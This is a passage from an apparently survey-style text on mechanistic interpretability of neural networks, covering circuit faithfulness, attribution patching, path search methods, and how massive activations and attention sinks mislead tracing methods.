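A pathway contains several components, so testing it means changing many connections at once. Pearl defines a path-specific effect for a chosen set of edges. Each component receives the values that result from x along the chosen edges and the values from x' along all other edges. The effect is the output of this modified network minus the output on x'. Path patching, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes as intervening on a specific path while leaving the rest of the network alone, applies the same idea to language models. The five paths in the example network have effects of 0, 4, −4, 3 and 3.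 These add up to 6, twice the total effect, because the path through a and the path through b can each supply the full value of m4.

The usual score for a circuit is its faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

faithfulness = (y(circuit) − y(empty)) / (y(full) − y(empty))

where y(circuit) is the output after ablating everything outside the circuit, y(empty) is the output after ablating everything, and y(full) is the output of the unmodified model. The output here is usually a logit difference. If the ablations use values from x', the numerator is the circuit's path-specific effect and the denominator is the total effect. Faithfulness is then the fraction of the total effect that the circuit transmits by itself.

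For the example network, with a and b kept whenever m4 is:

| Nodes kept | Output | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| m1 | 10 | 0 |
| m1, m2 | 14 | 1.33 |
| m1, m2, m3 | 10 | 0 |
| m1, m2, m4 | 17 | 2.33 |
| m4 | 13 | 1 |

A greedy trace that keeps one node per step selects m1 and scores 0. Keeping three nodes scores 0 if the trace ranks them by absolute value and 2.33 if it ranks them by signed value. The circuit with m4 alone scores exactly 1, although it leaves out m2 and m3, which are active but have effects that cancel.

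A score of 1.33 means the circuit produces more of the effect than the full model does. Whether that is good depends on the purpose, so Mueller and colleagues report two summaries of the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. The area under the curve is larger when the circuit includes components that raise performance, so a score of 1.33 counts in the circuit's favour. The area between the curve and 1 grows with any departure from the full model, so the same score counts as an error of 0.33.

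In their study of the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues added two further criteria, including completeness. A circuit is complete if removing any group of its nodes changes its output in the same way as removing that group from the full model. Suppose a circuit contains m4 and a but not b. Its faithfulness is 1, but ablating a lowers its output to 10, while the full model's output stays at 13 because b is still there. The circuit is therefore incomplete, since it lacks the redundant part b.

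The circuit of m4, a and b passes every such test. These completeness tests remove only nodes in the circuit, so they cannot detect that m2 and m3 are missing. Ablating m2 in the full model reveals the omission, because the output falls from 13 to 9 while the circuit predicts no change. The omission would also matter on an input that changed m2 but not m3.

A circuit is minimal if every node in it is necessary, at least after some of the others are removed. In the circuit made up of m4, a and b, node b is necessary because removing it lowers the output by 3 once a is gone. The circuit made up of m1 and m2 is not minimal, because ablating m1 never changes anything. *MIB* handles minimality more simply by comparing circuits at a range of sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them.

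### Estimating effects with gradients

Measuring indirect effects exactly takes a separate run for each component or edge. Attribution patching estimates them all at once from the gradient:

estimated indirect effect of m = (m(x) − m(x')) · ∂y/∂m

The gradient comes from the run on x, so the estimate assumes the output would keep changing at the same rate all the way to the counterfactual value, m(x'). Computing it for every component needs only one run on each input for the activations and one backward pass for the gradients. The activation × gradient score that Khakzar and colleagues used for image classifiers is the same formula with zero in place of m(x').

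Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the method to edges. An edge from u to v carries u's output into v's input. Its score is

score(u → v) = (u(x) − u(x')) · ∂y/∂v_in

where v_in is the total input to v. Using the gradient at v_in measures the effect of changing what u sends to v while leaving u's other connections alone. Syed and colleagues average the scores over many pairs of inputs, ignore the signs and keep the k highest-scoring edges in the whole network. They do not work backwards, so an edge can enter the circuit even if nothing downstream of it does.

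The estimates are exact for m1 to m4 in the example network because the output is a plain sum, but they are not exact for a and b. These two are tied at 3, so their maximum has no unique gradient, and software that splits the gradient evenly gives each a score of 1.5. The scores add up to the joint effect of 3, but the effect of each one alone is 0. If a were 3.01, it would receive the whole gradient and an estimated effect of 3.01, although its real effect would be 0.01.

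The opposite error, missing a real effect, occurs when a component has already reached the limit of its influence. Suppose the network passes on a value m only up to a ceiling of 1, and m is 3 on x and 0 on x'. The true effect is 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Syed and colleagues point out that a poor choice of output measure can cause this failure for every component. KL divergence, a common measure, compares the model's original output probabilities with those after patching. It is at its minimum before any patching, so every gradient is zero at that point.

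The integrated-gradients version reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several runs:

score(u → v) = (u(x) − u(x')) · (1/n) · Σ_k ∂y/∂v_in(k), for k = 1, …, n

In run k of n, the input embeddings lie a fraction k/n of the way from x' to x. A single run gives the ordinary edge score. In the ceiling example, if m rises in proportion, its values over five runs are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 in the first run and 0 in the others, so the estimate is 3 × 1/5 = 0.6, which is closer to the true effect of 1. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) uses five runs. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) spaces the runs slightly differently to include both endpoints, then sorts the edges by score and searches for the smallest set that performs well enough.

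These estimates can be quite inaccurate. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that attribution scores explained only 27% of the variation in the effects measured by patching (R² = 0.27). Yet on two of three tasks, the highest-scoring edges matched the circuits researchers had found by hand better than the edges ACDC selected. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* also reports highly faithful circuits on three tasks with three or more runs, even though the scores still approximated the patching results poorly. Scores can therefore rank edges well enough to select a circuit without accurately measuring each edge's effect. For this reason, Syed and colleagues suggest using attribution patching to discard most edges and then testing the rest with ACDC. This combination did better than attribution patching alone on the documentation task.

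### Causes that counterfactual tests miss

Even exact indirect effects have problems, which Mueller traces to the philosophical theory behind them. In the simplest version of that theory, one event causes another if both occur and the second would not have occurred without the first (Andreas and Günther, *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*). Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a window at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. If either rock had been missing, the other would still have broken the window, so by this definition neither rock caused the damage. Philosophers call such cases overdetermination.

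Components a and b are in the same position, and any method that ablates one component at a time will miss both. Backup components, which take effect only after an ablation, cause a related problem. Mueller expects some kinds of behaviour to be more redundant than others. If so, these omissions would systematically hide certain mechanisms, and accepting a few missed components for the sake of a fast search would bias the results.

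It is less clear how common this problem is in practice. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model as of 2024. Components with similar roles usually have additive effects, so ablating one still makes a measurable difference. Where the effects aren't additive, Mueller recommends activating components on inputs where they are normally inactive, as well as ablating them where they are active. This would find a and b, each of which raises the output by 3 when patched into the counterfactual run. Testing every combination of components would also work, but GPT-2 small's 144 heads alone have about 10⁴³ combinations. As a compromise, Mueller suggests greedy searches over sets, like the one Vig and colleagues used.

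The other problem Mueller raises affects backward tracing more directly. Causal dependence is not always transitive. C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. In a standard example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but the hiker's survival did not depend on the boulder.

In the example network, an earlier node that supplies both m2 and m3 affects m2, and m2 affects the output, but the earlier node's net effect on the output is zero. A greedy trace builds a path from local links, so it can find a chain in which each node affects the next but the first has no net effect on the output.

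Mueller gives two conditions that together rule this out. A must be able to produce every value that B can take, and every path from A to C must pass through B. Individual neurons and heads will rarely satisfy them, since many components feed into each one and many paths go around it. The whole residual stream between two layers is a better candidate, but it is usually too large to interpret as a single unit.

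Keeping only components that affect the output can leave out the steps that activate those components. Mueller gives the example of a circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The circuit included a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that led into that feature, so it did not explain how the model recognised a sequence. Mueller then traced the feature's activation instead of the output. The new circuit led from features for particular numbers in layer 0, through features for sequences of numbers in layer 1, to features for increasing sequences in layer 2. It also contained features for numbered citations, which may only reflect the texts in the dataset. This is a single case, but it supports tracing backwards from intermediate components, as long as we treat each edge as evidence only about the two nodes it connects.

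Other theories of causation do not rely on counterfactuals. In one, a cause transfers a conserved quantity to its effect. Mueller compares this to Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes, though their similarity scores do not guarantee a faithful circuit. Under such a theory, m1 could count as a cause of the output of 13 because it supplied 10 of the 13 units, but this would not explain why the output was 13 instead of 10. Mueller concludes that counterfactual tests remain the most practical option for neural networks, where researchers can intervene on any component.

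### How the choice of comparison affects the result

The indirect effect of m1 is zero only relative to the chosen counterfactual input. Suppose that on a third input m1 is 0 and every other component has the same value as on x. Compared with that input, the total effect is 10, all of it passes through m1, and the effect of m4 is zero. Ferrando and Voita criticize patching because its results depend in this way on the prompts a researcher writes.

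Supporters of patching mostly accept this point. Mueller and colleagues write in *MIB* that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. In an IOI sentence, for example, replacing a name with a random one tests how the model chooses the correct name over a random name, not how it produces the correct name. They fix the counterfactual inputs for every example in the benchmark so that all methods face the same comparison. This makes the scores comparable, but researchers still have to decide which comparison is worth making.

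A component's measured effect also depends on how the prompt is altered. Zhang and Nanda compared two methods: replacing a key word with a similar one, and adding random noise to the word's embedding. They first tested how GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, recalls facts such as the location of a landmark. The peak effect of restoring feed-forward layers was two to five times as high with noise as with word replacement. On the IOI task, the two methods identified different sets of heads. Noise made one head that detects repeated names appear harmful, although earlier work had found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's mechanism by producing activations that never occur in normal use. They recommend replacing words, which keeps the altered prompt realistic.

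Every causal claim involves a comparison. Pearl defines all the effects relative to a reference value of the input, and "why 13?" has no definite answer until someone specifies the alternative. Tracing contributions also involves a comparison, because it compares each component with zero. This doesn't require a second prompt, but the component may never be zero on any real text.

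## Does taking the largest step at each layer find the strongest complete path?

Taking the largest step at each layer does not always find the strongest complete path, even when every score is correct. Suppose two nodes feed the output. Node A contributes 5, made up of 1 from each of five input nodes. Node B contributes 4, all from a sixth input node. A greedy trace that keeps one node per step picks A and then one of A's five inputs, so it ends with a complete path worth 1, although the path through B is worth 4.

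This is a search error, because the scores are right but the procedure misses the highest-scoring path. In a scoring error, the score doesn't measure what the analyst wants to know. The example network from the earlier sections has a scoring error, since m1 contributes 10 but has no effect on the difference between the two inputs. A better search would still return m1 in that network. The search error here would also remain under a better score, because a greedy trace would still choose A over B.

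A contributes more than B, so the greedy choice is correct if the goal is only to find the largest node in the last layer. But a node's contribution is the total over all the paths through it, which makes it an unreliable guide to the best of those paths. The gap between the total and the best path can grow with depth. If each of A's inputs drew equally on five nodes of its own, the greedy path would be worth only 0.2.

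### Keeping several paths at once

The usual remedy is beam search, which keeps a fixed number of candidate paths at each step instead of one. With two candidates, the search keeps both A and B, extends each, and finds the path worth 4. Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoder method uses beam search. *Observable Propagation* (2023) combines it with path patching. Its search starts with the k most important single edges, extends each one backwards in its k best ways, and keeps the best k of the resulting k² paths. Each round tests every node as an extension of each of the k paths, so the computation grows in proportion to k.

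A search with a wider beam is less likely to miss the strongest path, but it still can. Ten nodes like A would fill a beam of ten and push out B. The analyst cannot tell from the result whether this happened, because the search never scores the continuations of paths it has dropped.

A search can also score each candidate together with the nodes already chosen. In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) pick one neuron per layer in an image classifier, starting from the input side. To score a candidate, they scale its activation and those of the neurons already chosen from zero up to their actual values, and add up the gradients of the output along the way. This accounts for how the neurons act together, but the search is still greedy because it fixes the neuron in each layer before scoring any in the next.

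### Influence patterns

In *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2021) search over groups of paths through BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words. A pattern, which is a sequence of nodes, represents the group of all paths that pass through every one of those nodes. A pattern with only an input word and the output represents all the paths between the two. Each added node narrows the group, until only one path is left.

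The influence of a path is the product of the gradients along it, averaged over a series of inputs between a blank baseline and the actual sentence. The influence of a pattern is the sum over all its paths. Lu and colleagues prove that this sum equals a much shorter expression:

influence(π) = average of (∂π_2/∂π_1) · (∂π_3/∂π_2) · … · (∂π_n/∂π_(n−1))

where π_1 to π_n are the nodes in the pattern. There is one gradient for each pair of neighbours, so nobody has to list the paths between them.

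The search, called guided pattern refinement, has four steps:

1. Start with a pattern that contains only the input word and the output, which is usually the logit of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one.
2. For every position in the next layer, compute the influence of the pattern with that position added.
3. Keep the position with the highest influence and repeat step 2 for the following layer.
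4. Go back over the finished sequence and choose, between each pair of positions, either one attention head or the skip connection, which carries the vector forward unchanged.

If a word counts against the correct answer overall, the search looks for the most negative influence instead.

The scores in step 2 cover the whole distance to the output, so a position that passes nothing on gets a low score, but each score is still a total over many paths. Suppose a word has an influence of 5 through one position, which then spreads evenly over five routes, and an influence of 4 through another, which stays on one route. The search chooses the first position, even though each of its paths carries only 1 and the single path through the second carries 4. This is the same mistake the backward trace made when it chose A.

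Lu and colleagues tested the patterns by ablation, keeping only the nodes in the patterns of words with a positive influence and setting everything else to zero. The seven tasks included choosing between "is" and "are", choosing between "himself" and "herself", and judging whether a film review was positive. Guessing gets about half the answers right.

| Nodes kept | Accuracy, lowest to highest of seven tasks |
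|---|---|
| Positions chosen by guided refinement | 96–100% |
| Best position in each layer, chosen separately | 71–95% |
| Random positions | 52–60% |
| Heads and skip connections chosen by guided refinement | 56–89% |
| Random heads and skip connections | 49–50% |
| Full model | 73–100% |

Choosing the positions as a sequence worked better than choosing each layer's best position separately. But the ablated model's accuracy is hard to interpret. It reached 99% accuracy on the choice between "himself" and "herself", while the full model reached 73%. The ablation removes much of what counts against the correct answer, so a high score shows that the kept nodes favour that answer, but is weaker evidence of how the full model decides. Accuracy fell considerably once the patterns narrowed to single heads and skip connections, which suggests that one path per word leaves out much of what the model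 needs.

Lu and colleagues prove only the short expression for influence, and they acknowledge that their search does not guarantee the best pattern. As evidence that it comes close, they compared the pattern it found for each of 100 words with 1,000 random patterns. In the agreement task, the patterns found beat an average of 999.96 of the 1,000 at the level of positions, and all of them at the level of heads. This is a weak test because the graph of heads has at least 10¹¹ paths. If one path in a million were stronger than the one found, the graph would contain at least 100,000 stronger paths, but 100,000 random draws would probably miss them all.

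### The contribution of a complete path

Liu and colleagues replaced the greedy search with an exact one. They define the contribution of a path through neurons i_0, i_1, …, i_L as

C = ∫₀¹ (x_i0 − x'_i0) · (∂A_1/∂A_0) · (∂A_2/∂A_1) · … · (∂A_L/∂A_(L−1)) dα

where A_l is the activation of the path's neuron in layer l, with A_0 as the input and A_L as the output. The variable α moves the input in a straight line from a baseline x' at 0 to the actual input x at 1. At each point on the line, the formula multiplies the change in the input by the gradients along the path. The integral adds up these products, which a computer approximates with a few dozen steps. Liu and colleagues point out that an earlier method by Lu and colleagues, influence paths, uses a mathematically equivalent quantity.

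By the chain rule, the output's rate of change at each point on the line is the sum of these products over all paths. Adding up the rates over the whole line gives the full change in output, y(x) − y(x'), so the contributions of all the paths add up to that change. Liu and colleagues then define the contribution of any part of the network as the sum over the paths that run through it. This makes a neuron's contribution the sum of the contributions of its outgoing edges, and the contributions of the neurons in any one layer add up to the full change in output. They call this property hierarchical completeness, and use it mainly to measure how much the paths through a neuron cancel.

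Patching effects do not add up in this way. Liu and colleagues give the example of a network that computes d = a + b − ab. It has a direct path from each input and a path from each input through the product. For a = b = 1, with zero as the baseline, the output is 1:

| Path | Contribution | Effect of removing only this path | Effect of keeping only this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, direct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
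| b, direct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a, through the product | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| b, through the product | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Here, each path's contribution is its average patching effect over every combination of the other paths being present or absent. This holds for some simple functions but not for networks in general.

If the counterfactual input is the baseline and each component changes in proportion to α, the five path contributions in the example network are 0, 4, −4, 1.5 and 1.5. This assumes that the software splits the gradient evenly when a and b are equal. The contributions add up to the total effect of 3, whereas the path-specific effects added up to 6. The score for m1 is also zero, which corrects the scoring error. For a and b, the score is as fragile as attribution patching.

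Liu and colleagues also compared contributions with patching in a trained network that recognises handwritten digits. For the 100 strongest paths through one neuron, they measured the patching effect under 3,001 different settings of the other neurons in its layer. The contributions followed the patching effects closely, which supports the contribution score as a causal measure, at least for this neuron.

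### Finding the strongest paths exactly

If a path's score is a single product of fixed numbers, finding the strongest path is easy. A program can work backwards from the output, recording the strongest route from each neuron to the output. This route doesn't depend on how a path reached the neuron, so the program never has to list all the paths. This method works for gradients at a single input. It would also work for the shares in an attribution graph, which are fixed once the graph exists, so there is no need to search for the graph's strongest path greedily.

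The shortcut can fail when averaging over several inputs, because a neuron may have no single best route onward. Suppose there are two steps between the baseline and the input. One route onward from a neuron has strengths of 3 in the first step and 0 in the second, while another has strengths of 0 and 5. A path that arrives with strengths of 2 and 0 should take the first route, for a total of 6, while a path that arrives with 0 and 2 should take the second, for a total of 10.

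Liu and colleagues get around this with upper bounds:

1. For each step and each neuron, record the strength of the strongest route to the output, ignoring signs.
2. Treat each partial path from the input as the group of all complete paths that begin with it. To get an upper bound for the group, multiply the partial path's strength in each step by the strongest onward route in that step, and add up the results.
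3. Keep the groups in a queue with the highest bound first. Take the first group, split it by adding each possible next neuron, and return the smaller groups to the queue. A complete path enters the queue with its exact contribution.
4. When a complete path reaches the front of the queue, output it. Stop after k paths.

No path can exceed its group's bound, because the bound allows a different onward route in each step, while a real path must use the same one throughout. So when a complete path reaches the front of the queue, it is at least as strong as every path behind it, including those the program hasn't examined. The first k complete paths to reach the front are therefore the k strongest in absolute size.

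The same idea solves the opening example. A search running backwards from the output would give A a bound of 1 and B a bound of 4, so it would explore B first. This search ranks a node by the most that any one of its paths could contribute, rather than by the total of its paths, as the greedy trace does.

Liu and colleagues tested simpler searches on a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons and more than a billion paths. To include all the strongest paths, a beam search over the most important edges had to list about 100 times as many paths as requested, and a beam search over the most important neurons about 10,000 times as many. Search errors therefore occur in trained networks as well as in constructed examples. A computer can easily list ten million paths to find the top thousand, but an analyst without the exact answer would not know that ten million were needed.

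Liu and colleagues also apply the figure of 10,000 to guided pattern refinement. The figure may not be exactly the same there, because that search scores each candidate together with the nodes already in the pattern, and because BERT is a very different network.

The exact search has no guaranteed running time. If the bounds are loose, it can spend a long time on groups that contain no strong path. The largest network tested was the 12-layer classifier, which has about 10²⁸ paths. The search found the 100,000 strongest paths in this network in 11 minutes on a laptop with 36 GB of memory, but memory use peaked at 80 GB. A more compact version of the queue used far less memory but made the search 1.8 to 12 times slower.

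Language models are much wider. The search needs a table of gradients for every unit in one layer with respect to every unit in the layer before, and Liu and colleagues estimate that one such table for GPT-2 small would take up 2.5 TB. A program could compute the entries only as it needs them, but this would take more time. It could also treat a whole attention head as one unit, but then the bounds are harder to compute. For now, searches for neuron-level paths in language models must use approximations.

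### From scored edges to a circuit

Many researchers want a circuit of a given size instead of a list of paths. They score every edge, for example with attribution patching, and choose which edges to keep. In their benchmark *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues describe two ways to choose them. The top-n method takes the n highest-scoring edges wherever they are, which can leave a circuit with no complete path from input to output. Greedy growth starts from the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit.

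Mueller and colleagues used top-n for most methods because it is simpler, and found that only information flow routes needed greedy growth to perform well. That method scores the inputs to each node as shares that add up to 1. If a node has only one input, that input scores 1 even if the node hardly matters, so scores at different nodes are not comparable. Greedy growth at least ensures that each new edge leads to a node already in the circuit.

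A circuit grown greedily from the output is not necessarily the best one of its size. Suppose the circuit in the opening example is limited to two edges. Top-n and greedy growth both start with the edge from A to the output, which scores 5. Greedy growth then adds the edge from B to the output, which scores 4, and reaches the two-edge limit before it reaches an input. The best connected choice is the path through B, whose two edges score 4 each.

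Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, find the best connected choice with integer linear programming, a standard technique for optimising yes-or-no decisions. Each edge e has a score s_e and a variable x_e, which is 1 if the circuit includes the edge and 0 if not. The program maximises

Σ s_e · x_e, subject to Σ x_e ≤ k

where k is the largest number of edges allowed. Further constraints require that every node in the circuit has an edge leading in, unless it is the input, and an edge leading out, unless it is the output.

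They entered this method in a 2025 competition based on *MIB*, together with two other changes. One recomputes the scores on ten resampled datasets and drops edges whose sign is unstable. For IOI in GPT-2 small, 9.1% of edges had a positive score on some samples and a negative score on others. The other change reserves a fixed part of the circuit for edges with positive scores. On validation data, the area under the faithfulness curve, where higher is better, was:

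| Model and task | Greedy | Integer programming | Greedy, stable edges only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 2.93 | 2.92 | 3.19 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 2.26 | 2.19 | 2.62 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | 5.44 | 5.35 | 5.61 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 1.82 | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| Gemma-2, science questions | 1.92 | 1.92 | 1.98 |

Integer programming alone made little difference except on one task, while dropping unstable edges helped on all six. On the other measure, distance from the full model's behaviour, integer programming helped in three cases and hurt in three, and dropping unstable edges hurt in four.

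The results on the competition's hidden test data were similar. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the integer-programming entry reached areas of 1.89 on IOI in GPT-2 small and 1.71 in Qwen-2.5. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.89 and 1.73 for the baseline. It also describes another entry, which averages the edge scores from four techniques. That entry reached 2.43 and 1.88, so better edge scores helped more than a better search in this competition.

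Nikankin and colleagues came to a similar conclusion. Integer programming achieved much higher total scores than greedy selection, but the circuits were hardly more faithful. They take this as a sign that the scores are inaccurate. Adding up the scores of separate edges could also be the wrong objective, because removing several edges together can have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. Mueller and colleagues raise this possibility to explain a surprising result. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, circuits built from exact patching effects were 0.49 away from the full model's behaviour, while those built from gradient estimates were only 0.02 away. The exact method also used fewer examples, which may partly explain the difference.

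Scoring complete paths instead of edges does not reliably solve this. Another entry in the competition, Isolating Path Effects, measures the effect of removing a single path while leaving all others in place. Arad and colleagues report that its circuits were 0.02 away from the full model on IOI in GPT-2 small, but 0.57 away in Qwen-2.5, where random circuits were 0.72 away.

### Greedy searches that test each step

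Some searches ablate components at each step instead of relying on estimated scores. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) works backwards from a transformer's output and blocks one attention route at a time. It keeps a route if blocking it lowers accuracy by more than two percentage points, then looks for routes into the newly kept position. The paper describes the resulting circuit as sufficient for the task, but does not claim that it is the smallest or only such circuit.

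*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works in the opposite direction, starting with the whole network and removing components one at a time as long as the remaining circuit stays faithful. It stops when no single component can be removed without breaking faithfulness. This guarantees only a locally minimal circuit, because two components might be removable together even if neither is removable alone.

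In the example network, suppose that a circuit counts as faithful if its output stays at 13, and that each removed component takes its counterfactual value. The procedure tests the components in order. It first removes m1, which changes nothing. It keeps m2 and m3, since removing either one alone changes the output. It also keeps m4, removes a because b can replace it, and then has to keep b. The result is m2, m3, m4 and b. The circuit with only m4 and b would also give 13, but the procedure misses it because it never tries removing m2 and m3 together. If it had tested b before a, it would have kept a instead of b. Every measurement is exact, so the extra components and the dependence on order come from the search.

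## Why can the largest activations matter least?

The largest activations in many language models are nearly the same on every input, so they cannot explain why a model's output differs between two prompts. In the example network, m1 is a constant that adds 10 on either input. Trained language models have far more extreme constants.

### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues examined the individual numbers in the residual stream in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). They call a number a massive activation if its absolute value is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median in its layer. When the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 processed a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers in a layer met this definition. The two largest averaged 2,557 and −1,507 over 100 passages, while the median was about 0.2. They always appeared in the same two coordinates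 of the vector, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

The researchers then set only these few numbers to zero, or to their average over 100 passages, in the layer where they first appear, and let the model continue as usual. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on five tasks |
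|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Llama 2 7B | Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| Llama 2 7B | Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Llama 2 13B | Set to their mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

With the massive activations at zero, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm.

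The two ablations give opposite results because zeroing a value tests whether later layers depend on its presence, while mean ablation tests whether its variation between inputs carries information that the model uses. Here the later layers depend on the value, but its variation carries almost no information. The same is true of m1. Setting it to zero lowers the output on x from 13 to 3, while setting it to its mean of 10 leaves the output at 13. Backward tracing ranks such constants highly because it compares components with zero.

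Zeroing m1 lowers the output on both inputs by 10, so the difference of 3 between them survives, whereas zeroing massive activations destroys the model's ability to tell one answer from another. The example network would reproduce this loss if its output were (m1/10) × (m2 + m3 + m4), which is 3 on x and 0 on the counterfactual input. With m1 at zero, the output would be 0 on both. Every effect in this modified network requires m1, but m1 is not the source of any difference. An account of how the network works at all should therefore include m1, while an explanation of one particular difference can treat it as fixed.

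### How normalisation makes them constant

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) follows massive activations through the layers. One or two early blocks write the extreme values, the residual stream carries them through the middle of the network, and one or a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 attention and feed-forward blocks, the 4th block writes them and the 62nd cancels them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer and that their direction then stays stable.

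In between, each block reads the residual stream through a normalisation step:

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

where h is the vector at one position, d is the number of entries in it and ‖h‖ is its length. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 entries, so √d is 64. At a position with massive activations of 2,557 and −1,507, the length is about 2,970. After normalisation these two entries are about 55 and −32, while an entry of 0.2 shrinks to 0.004. Hardly anything specific to the token is left, and every later block reads almost the same vector at that position on every prompt. Sun, Canziani and colleagues therefore describe massive activations as implicit parameters of the model.

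Normalisation also explains why the variation in these values has almost no effect on later blocks. Over the 100 passages, the larger value had a standard deviation of 141 and the smaller one 83, each 5.5% of its average. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the ratio between massive entries is almost fixed. When both grow by the same proportion, dividing by the length cancels the growth. Subtracting each activation's counterfactual value would not solve the ranking problem, because a standard deviation of 141 is still far larger than the 0.3 of a median-sized entry.

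Gradients, by contrast, understate the effect of the massive entries. Zeroing these entries ruins Llama 2, but activation × gradient predicts that it would do almost nothing to any block that reads the vector through normalisation. Rescaling the whole vector doesn't change the normalised result, and the massive entries account for nearly all of the vector's norm, so the gradient in their direction is close to zero.

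### Size does not predict the damage from zeroing

Llama 2 turned out to be an extreme case. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated both ablations on a wider range of models, using the same definition of "massive". These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
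| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Replacing the massive activations with their mean did no harm in any of the seven models. Setting them to zero caused damage that ranged from slight to total, and Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models it would damage badly. The damage tends to be greater in models whose massive activations rise quickly, stay level and fall quickly, but Gemma 7B is an exception. They found no massive activations in OLMo 2 7B.

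Models need these constants because of how they were built and trained, not because the task requires them. When Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with explicit constant terms in its attention heads, massive activations did not form. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also suppressed them by changing the normalisation, without making the model worse at predicting text. At positions with massive activations, tracing the largest contributions will lead back to the same early block on any prompt, much as tracing information flow routes finds the same general-purpose heads on unrelated sentences.

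### Large attention weights on small vectors

Large attention weights can also be a poor guide to importance. In Llama 2 7B, most attention after the second layer goes to the two tokens with massive activations. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks because they attract attention regardless of their meaning. If an analyst traced information backwards through the largest attention weights, many routes would end at one of these sinks, the first token of the prompt.

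Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, showed why this is misleading. A head's output at position i is a weighted sum:

output_i = Σ_j α_ij · f(x_j)

where α_ij is the attention weight on position j and f(x_j) is the transformed vector that the head moves from there. The contribution of position j is the whole product. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.2.

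Kobayashi and colleagues measured the attention weights and the lengths of the transformed vectors in BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found very large attention weights on commas, full stops and the separator tokens that mark the end of each paragraph. They found that the transformed vectors of these tokens were short. For separators, the rank correlation between the attention weight and the vector's length was −0.69, so the two largely offset each other. For ordinary words it was −0.06. Common words also contributed less because their vectors were shorter, while their attention weights were hardly lower. In a German-to-English translation model, the lengths of the weighted vectors matched source words to their translations more accurately than the weights did.

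The length of the weighted vector is a better score than the attention weight, but a long vector can still be nearly the same at every position. Sun, Chen and colleagues found this in models with massive activations, where the part of a head's output from the sink tokens barely changes between positions and so acts like a constant added to the rest of the output.

A sink can also have an effect without contributing anything. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so attention on the sink reduces the weight on everything else. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on a sink whose vector is zero and 0.1 on a name whose vector has length 2. The output has length 0.2, all of it from the name. If we remove the sink, the name receives the full weight and the output grows tenfold, to length 2. Any method that holds attention weights at their original values will miss this effect.

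Recent work supports this account of sinks. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites research that interprets the sink as a place where a head can put surplus attention without adding to the information it moves. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that sinks adjust how much each head outputs and bias some heads towards nearby words. They also showed that changing the normalisation can suppress massive activations without removing the sinks.

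### Neurons that regulate confidence

The normalisation just before the logits can also hide a component's effect on them. Suppose a neuron adds a vector v to the final vector h, that v is at right angles to h, and that the matrix turns v into zero for every token. The neuron then has no direct contribution to any logit. But it makes the final vector longer, so normalisation shrinks everything else in it, and every logit is multiplied by

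‖h‖ / √(‖h‖² + ‖v‖²)

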